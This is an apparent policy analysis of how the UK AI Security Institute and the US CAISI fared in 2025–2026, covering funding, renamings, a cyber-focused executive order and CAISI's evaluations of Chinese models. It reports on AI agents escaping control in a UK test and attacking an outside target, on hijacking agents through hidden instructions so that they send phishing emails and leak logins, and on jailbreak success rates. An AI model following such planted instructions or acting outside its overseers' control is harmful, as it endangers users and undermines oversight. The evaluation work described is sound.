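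Early outside reaction was mixed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the incident report "admirably thorough" and noted that it came out within a week, which compared well with OpenAI's account of its own incident. The article also asked why AISI was running internet-connected hacking tests without better live monitoring just four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked an outside target. That criticism is fair, and AISI concedes most of it in its report.

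The MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026), which scrutinises business policy, had a separate complaint. On 7 September, the committee's chair wrote to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, to protest that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI finally offered fell in a parliamentary recess, the committee said.

The committee's later verdict was much warmer. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI "an internationally recognised centre of expertise" and its work "invaluable", but complained that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. They said the recent incidents had damaged trust in AI and proposed measures including more government powers over developers.

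Ministers also relied on AISI more after the accident than before it. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI would help develop ways to contain AI agents that cause harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In late November AISI wrote to Burnham that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee. His office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

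The accident may even have helped AISI, because it gave the institute first-hand evidence of the danger it had been warning about. Several AI companies were admitting to similar failures at the time, and a public body that let its test agents loose in a year without such admissions might have fared much worse.

The institute's access to models was less secure than its reputation at home. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that in September Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished. By 12 October Narayan had said that Britain had kept its access after talks with the White House, and that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Trump's request was about who should test first, so it is little evidence of what Washington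 thought of the July accident.

### Staff, money and the October 2026 Budget

AISI has grown steadily under both names. The public figures for staff and money do not always cover the same years, but they clearly show growth.

| Financial year | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 23 new researchers between October and February | £100 million for the original taskforce |
| 2024–25 | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | The level that the government promised to maintain to 2030, subject to need |
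| 2025–26 | More than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026 | Covered by the same promise |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | No target announced | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, plus £120 million from the 2026 Budget |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the £240 million as part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026–27. Spread evenly, AISI's share would be £60 million a year. Four months after renaming the institute to emphasise security, the government was therefore funding most of its model testing through a programme for growth.

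Despite its funding, AISI faced upheaval around it. When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his government broke up the science department that housed AISI and moved much of that department's work into a larger business ministry. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a merger takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked ministers to make sure AISI could keep its momentum (Computer Weekly).

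The reassurance came in the Budget of 28 October, which gave AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not state how many years this money covers, although it gives a period for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. If the £120 million is spread over the three full financial years left in the Spending Review period, it adds £40 million a year and raises AISI's average funding to about £100 million a year.

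The rest of the security package was larger than AISI's share:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and businesses.
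- £60 million for a "cyber shield", meaning AI agents that defend against attacks.
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

Ministers justified this spending mainly by its effect on growth. The Treasury said the package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" and would encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI. The Budget document stated more bluntly that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure" (quoted in Professional Security, 2026). Kyle had made nearly the same argument when he renamed the institute 20 months earlier.

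The National Agentic Security Unit is the newest part of the package because it is meant to deal with AI agents that cause harm without being told to. In Munich, the government had described security as protection against people who misuse AI. By the 2026 Budget, it was also funding protection against the models themselves under the heading of national security.

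## What happened to the American testing centre under its new name?

CAISI kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers after the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreements with five developers, up from two. Its public reports changed more than its tests did, switching from American models to Chinese ones after the renaming. This suited a government that wanted to show that American AI was ahead.

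### The order went, the institute stayed

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which ended developers' duty to report to the government but did not abolish the institute, which belonged to the Commerce Department. Three days later he signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the response to that order (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026).

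The staff's jobs looked less secure. In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of probationary employees, meaning recent hires with little job protection. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were recent hires. But testing continued. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that early in Trump's term the centre worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could carry out offensive hacking or help with weapons. The agreements for that work dated from Biden's presidency.

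### What Lutnick attacked, kept and added

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear what he meant, since the institute had no power to regulate or censor anybody and companies gave it their models voluntarily. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

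Lutnick kept most of the testing and justified it on national security grounds, which he had just accused others of abusing. CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Cyber and biological risks had already been central to the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

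The word "demonstrable" matters because some risks are easier to demonstrate than others. Testers can show that a model finds flaws in software by letting it find some. In mid-2025 it was much harder to show that a future model might escape its developer's control. Lutnick did not mention that danger, bias or harm to users. The phrase "such as" left room for other subjects, but staff deciding what to work on would have noticed which ones the secretary had named.

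The additions mostly concerned other countries. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people used foreign AI, and look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' models. Lutnick did not ask it to look for such behavior in American models, although they can also deceive their users. The statement's introduction does refer more generally to finding threats in systems from the United States and abroad.

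CAISI was also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Opposing foreign regulation is an awkward job for a testing body, because if its tests find a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to oppose.

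Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact with the government. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) point out that OpenAI had made a similar proposal in March 2025, to turn the institute into a single "front door" for companies. They read the renaming as a choice of speed and competitiveness over long-term safety and public accountability. They argue that a focus on security is easy to measure but may be too narrow, because safety work also has to consider catastrophic risks from new models.

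Carvão and colleagues analysed the 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan to show whose views had prevailed. They classed 41% of submissions from large technology companies as favouring faster development with few limits, while nearly 94% of civil society groups stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. Because the commenters chose to write in, their views are a poor measure of public opinion. The comments also concerned the whole plan, of which the testing body was a small part. The article appeared a month after the renaming, before CAISI had published any evaluations under its new name. Its prediction was reasonable given Lutnick's words, but the centre's later work supports only part of it.

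### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. According to the House Science Committee, it recommended that CAISI, often together with other agencies:

- lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new kinds of security flaw
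- help build a national "ecosystem" of AI evaluations
- give priority to research on how models work internally, how to keep them under human control and how to make them resist attack
- help collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects
- help protect critical infrastructure, prepare the government for AI incidents and write security standards for data centres
- recruit leading AI researchers

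The item on human control is surprising because Lutnick's statement had left the subject out, and because the plan's subtitle presents it as a strategy for winning a race. The White House was less interested in social harms. It wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. The British government had made a similar cut five months earlier, when it removed bias from AISI's remit but kept loss of control.

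The plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The House committee's account of the plan includes no similar instruction to publish tests of American models. This difference alone could explain much of what CAISI published over the following year.

### DeepSeek on trial

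CAISI's first big report came out on 30 September 2025. Its staff tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), alongside four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar work.

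The security results were more striking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent follow them instead of its user's instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

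CAISI also tested for propaganda and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI made its own test because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

Lutnick presented all this as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That made the report easy to dismiss as politics, as Hartford did in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models and so has a stake in the matter, objects that outsiders cannot reproduce private benchmarks and that CAISI found no backdoors or spying in the models. Hartford also accuses the report of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and downloading the model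 to run locally, which does not.

Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. This is partly wrong, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, but it was the only one. CAISI also tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. Its use of private benchmarks is easier to defend. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and keeping the questions private guards against inflated scores.

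The jailbreaking figures matter to a business that builds a product on DeepSeek and relies on the model's refusals. They are much less useful for judging what a determined criminal could do, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards. CAISI pointed this out in a later report on a different Chinese model.

### How far behind is China?

A second report, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed leading American models, even older ones, on cyber and software tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On one mathematics test it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%.

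CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, but its own scores were more mixed. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored about 14 percentage points higher on another cyber benchmark and about 7 points higher on each of the two mathematics tests. When tested for propaganda, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

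The third report made the most ambitious claim. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it lagged about eight months behind the frontier. To reach a single figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

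pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success.

On that scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Among American models, V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

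Six of the nine benchmarks show where the gap came from:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

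V4 Pro fell far behind on the top three tests and was close on the others. Brand and Lambert (2026) criticise all three in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public ranking.

The weighting adds to the problem. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each subject. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each among the nine, and software had two, so on those nine the three disputed benchmarks would carry half the total weight (a fifth, a fifth and a tenth).

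CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. To check that its set-up was not lowering the model's scores, it also repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same score. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose were more favourable to V4 Pro and put it level with models only two months old.

An outside comparison suggests that CAISI's estimate is somewhat high. Brand and Lambert cite an index by the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar method on other benchmarks and puts the gap at three to seven months since early 2025. They also object that both measures use simple test programs instead of the software in which developers train their models to work. Better set-ups could change the ranking in either direction. The two writers disagree on this, and Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert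 does.

The report's findings on cost were awkward for Lutnick, who had advertised DeepSeek's weakness seven months earlier. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI listed this among its key findings, which it probably would not have done if it were writing propaganda.

Two more assessments followed in July 2026. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as an American model about six months older. In cyber skills, it judged the model similar to an American one about four months older. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed, since they allowed help with cyber attacks but the model seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

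The other, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows that the two institutes still tested models together. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries. The testers ran the closed American models with their safeguards disabled.

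In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credited CAISI's DeepSeek research with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing had prompted the letter.

### Agreements with five developers

The centre's work with American developers produced far less public material. CAISI's test attack on ChatGPT Agent, weeks after the renaming, did become public. Some other public results for American models came from the reports on Chinese models, which included the American ones for comparison. The report on DeepSeek, for example, includes GPT-5.5's score of 71% on the hard cyber test.

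On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release and carry out joint research. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

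The new agreements added companies and also allowed testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Staff from across the government could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies.

All five companies still took part voluntarily, but they had some reason to cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. The companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the threat of compulsory review can't fully explain their cooperation.

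Anthropic's participation is the most surprising. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court when Anthropic renewed its agreement with CAISI. Technical testing evidently continued despite the company's dispute with another part of the government.

NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, but did not say how many were done under each name, or how many came before or after a model's release. The figure isn't directly comparable to the British count of more than 30 models, because CAISI may have evaluated some models more than once. Even so, a small office did a lot of testing that the public never saw, and the figure strongly suggests that the administration had not shut testing down.

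### Burns, Fall and an acting director

CAISI could not keep a director while it was expanding its agreements. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. He was out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting with the Pentagon.

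A Commerce official gave a blander account, thanking Burns and saying that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Both accounts can be true, but the reported reason matters for recruitment. CAISI was supposed to hire leading researchers under the AI Action Plan, and most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them. Anyone thinking of leaving a company for the centre could now see what might happen if that company fell out with the White House.

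The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had since spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). Fall was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements.

On 20 July, three months after the appointment, the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the job had always been temporary. That may be true, but the April announcement quoted by Mitchell called Fall "the next Director" and gave no time limit.

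Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. In November the centre still had none, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

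It is also unclear how much authority the directors had. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre around the time of Burns's removal. Other people may therefore have made the main decisions while Fall and Raman ran the office.

### How much did the testing change?

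Tom's Hardware concluded in May 2026 that the centre's core function had stayed largely the same. That seems right for cyber and weapons risks. According to CAISI, staff tested whether attackers could hijack agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the centre was renamed. The tests used simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. Staff later tested DeepSeek's models for hijacking, and in 2026 CAISI still called such attacks a key area of its work.

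The renamed centre also continued its research on how to test, which depends little on whether its name contains "safety" or "innovation". NIST lists papers from the centre on the statistics of evaluations and on practices after a model's release. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, and with the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, on evaluating AI systems (Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

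The centre did change which models it reports on publicly, and the Action Plan's instruction to publish on Chinese models is a more direct cause than the new name. These reports have some value for safety, since businesses around the world use Chinese open-weight models and had little independent information about their weaknesses. But unlike the 2024 report on Claude, they don't show how well the safeguards on a new American model work before its release.

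The published model reports also stopped covering models' skill at AI development. In 2024 the American testers had measured how well Claude could improve a machine-learning model, which matters if AI systems are to build their successors. The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro include no such test. Both cover cyber attacks, software, science and mathematics, and the DeepSeek report adds abstract reasoning. CAISI may have tested American models for this skill in private, as its remit allowed. By then the British institute was publishing reports on sabotage and cheating by models, while the American reports concentrated on how far China was behind.

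## Why did American model testing move towards the security agencies?

American model testing moved towards the security agencies because a cyber threat alarmed the Trump administration in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model could find flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and governments depend on. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted security to count for more in decisions about such models, and in June they got an executive order to that effect. It gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. CAISI continued testing, but by the following week officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments.

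### The order Trump would not sign

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign a first version of the executive order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Binkley (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

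The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Bessent wanted Trump to sign it, as did Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, who had written to Trump asking for stricter oversight than the draft contained. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, the OpenAI lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the period from 90 days to 14.

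David Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar, did the most to stop the order. Officials had briefed him on the draft and thought he could accept it. He began to object late on the night before the signing ceremony, then phoned Trump in the morning without telling White House staff. *The Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called too. But according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*, Musk wrote that he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

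Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* sets out Sacks's arguments and the replies from officials who had worked on the draft:

- Companies would feel obliged to wait for clearance, whatever the order said about being voluntary. The drafters had tried to prevent this with a clause ruling out compulsory licences.
- Reviews could hold up even small updates to existing models. Officials answered that the order covered only frontier models and would not catch minor updates.
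- A later president could use the system more harshly. Officials pointed out that a later president would not be bound by the order in any case.

The last reply is only partly convincing. A future president could write a new order, but it is easier to make an existing review compulsory than to build one from nothing. Sacks had made this point on his podcast earlier in May, when he accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to create permanent machinery in Washington. He also said that reviews before release would solve a problem that hardly existed, because Anthropic was already keeping Mythos from the public. Anthropic was doing so in May, but nothing required other companies to be as careful.

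Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the draft order but acknowledged its drawbacks. A company that took part would launch later than one that did not, and they cite an analyst who counted six model releases in three months, which CAISI might not have had the staff to review. They still thought the order worthwhile. They argued that without one, the government would get access to models through back channels and would have to improvise when a dangerous one appeared.

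Other explanations for the cancellation are less flattering. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites reports that the chief executives could not come and had offered to send deputies. One source told reporters that Trump simply hates regulation.

### The milder order was nearly the same

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, twelve days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences from the May draft. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. A comparison of the two texts confirms that the other changes are minor edits to wording.

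The signed order was milder than the draft in one respect, the length of the window, and the companies that had asked for 14 days got most of what they wanted. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". The fear that a voluntary system might become compulsory applied as much to the signed text as to the draft.

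### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. Much of the rest concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their computer systems, and the Treasury had the same time to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. That is an unusual job for a finance ministry, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect it reflects Bessent's influence on AI policy since Mythos. Banks had been among the first to worry about the model.

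Model testing comes in section 3, which gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the following process:

| Step | Who acts | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test | The Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cyber agency | A classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Set the threshold | The director of the NSA, after consulting White House, cyber and defence officials | The level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" |
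| Decide whether a model is covered | The federal government; on the usual reading, the director of the NSA | Developers may ask about models they are still building |
| Give access | The developer, if it chooses to | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Choose the trusted partners | The government and the developer together | Early access, to help protect critical infrastructure |

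The order is unclear about who decides. It directs the three departments to determine the threshold, but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, and it leaves open who judges whether a particular model has crossed it. Most analysts assume that the director does both. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to this arrangement because an agency that both sets a standard and judges by it has no outside check on its mistakes.

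Under the order, a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, such as operators of power grids or banks. Several accounts misstate this period. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, for example, counts the 30 days back from public release. If a company planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order does not say how long the partners should have the model to themselves, so the total could be longer or shorter. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

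For cyber tests, 30 days is workable. By the British institute's estimates, only the longest attack exercises by experts would be tight.

Under the clause against licensing, nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority to block a release, but the clause does not stop them from using other laws. Trump's order to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's most advanced models came within two weeks of the signing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as an export control and says the decision was technically the Commerce Department's. A company could join the voluntary scheme and still face a compulsory restriction from another part of the government.

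The law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary terms to become obligatory in practice, because a company that stays out while its rivals take part may face informal pressure. It adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, since the criteria are secret, and that foreign companies may not want to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

The order also leaves out what happens when a test goes badly. On the eve of the cancelled ceremony, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft postponed the question of what to do with a model that the reviewers considered dangerous. The signed text does not settle that question. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a cross-party group on AI, criticised the lack of guidance on dealing with threats that a review finds.

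Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its own developer, would not be covered unless it was also very good at cyber attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a continuing move from AI safety to AI security. The service, which advises Congress, also points out that the scheme does not cover developers that decline to take part, and that the order provides no new money for its tasks.

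The order does not mention CAISI. It names CAISI's parent, NIST, only among the officials whom the three departments must consult. The May draft had the departments consult NIST's director directly, but the signed version has them do so through the commerce secretary.

### CAISI stops publishing

The week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The article, available through Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also reported that White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer dates the removal to May and says the Commerce Department gave no reason. Neither account says that the agreements ended.

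These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other, and the White House did not deny the instruction when the *Journal* asked about it. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

The motive is harder to establish. A pause while officials write new rules is normal, but some of the *Journal*'s sources saw this one as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for control of model testing. Some officials resented it and thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June slightly supports their suspicion, because its section on AI threats lists security officials but not CAISI.

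OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, so the dispute did not divide safety advocates from the industry. The company had an obvious reason to prefer CAISI, since it already knew the centre's testers and security officials might have delayed its releases. Sacks opposed strict testing regardless of who did it.

The halt was also less complete than it first sounded. On 17 July CAISI released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, nine days after finishing it. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. The joint report with Britain on Kimi K3 appeared in the same month. Both models are Chinese, so CAISI was silent mainly about American models, and it had already published little about those since its first renaming.

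CAISI's lack of influence may matter more than its silence. Transformer's sources say that CAISI kept testing frontier models as before, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the model went offline. Yet the decision on that model came out of a contest between Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, and the test results apparently had little effect on it. The same was true when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer also compared the safety documents for these models, in which the companies credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

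That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies choose what to put in such documents and CAISI may have shared classified findings. Funding explains part of the difference. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, and according to Transformer, the British institute had almost six times as much.

### A framework that nobody outside could read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework, around the order's deadline. It did not publish the document or explain how it would measure models or when companies would start using the process (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret.

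Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on the day of the announcement. Their complaint was mostly about business, as reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that if the government can suddenly cut off access to an American model through a "black-box" process, customers at home and abroad may choose Chinese models, which anyone can download and keep. The argument uses the administration's own concern about China to oppose its secrecy. The senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, and said the process needed a basis in law.

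A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers cannot train on benchmark tasks they have not seen, and attackers might learn from detailed results which models to use. But those reasons do not justify hiding the rules of the process, such as how a company applies, how long a review lasts or what makes a firm a trusted partner. Liu objects that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although that choice decides which companies can repair their systems first. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the order,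 had warned in May that it could let officials pick winners and losers.

### An accord, a task force and a third name

In the autumn the administration added a second approach, in which companies would police themselves. It had already circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body for the developers of the most advanced models, but that order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At a White House lunch on 29 September, Trump and technology executives produced a simpler document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

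The leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Zuckerberg is also said to have been one of the executives who helped stop the May order, to which the accord is a voluntary companion.

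Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the companies promised. They will monitor what their models can do, and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and use. They will maintain internal monitoring teams, pay for independent assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any faults. The named dangers are cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems.

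The accord therefore covers alignment, which the June order left out. The government tests in secret whether a model can hack, while auditors hired by the developer check whether the model does what the developer wants. The public has no right to see the results of either.

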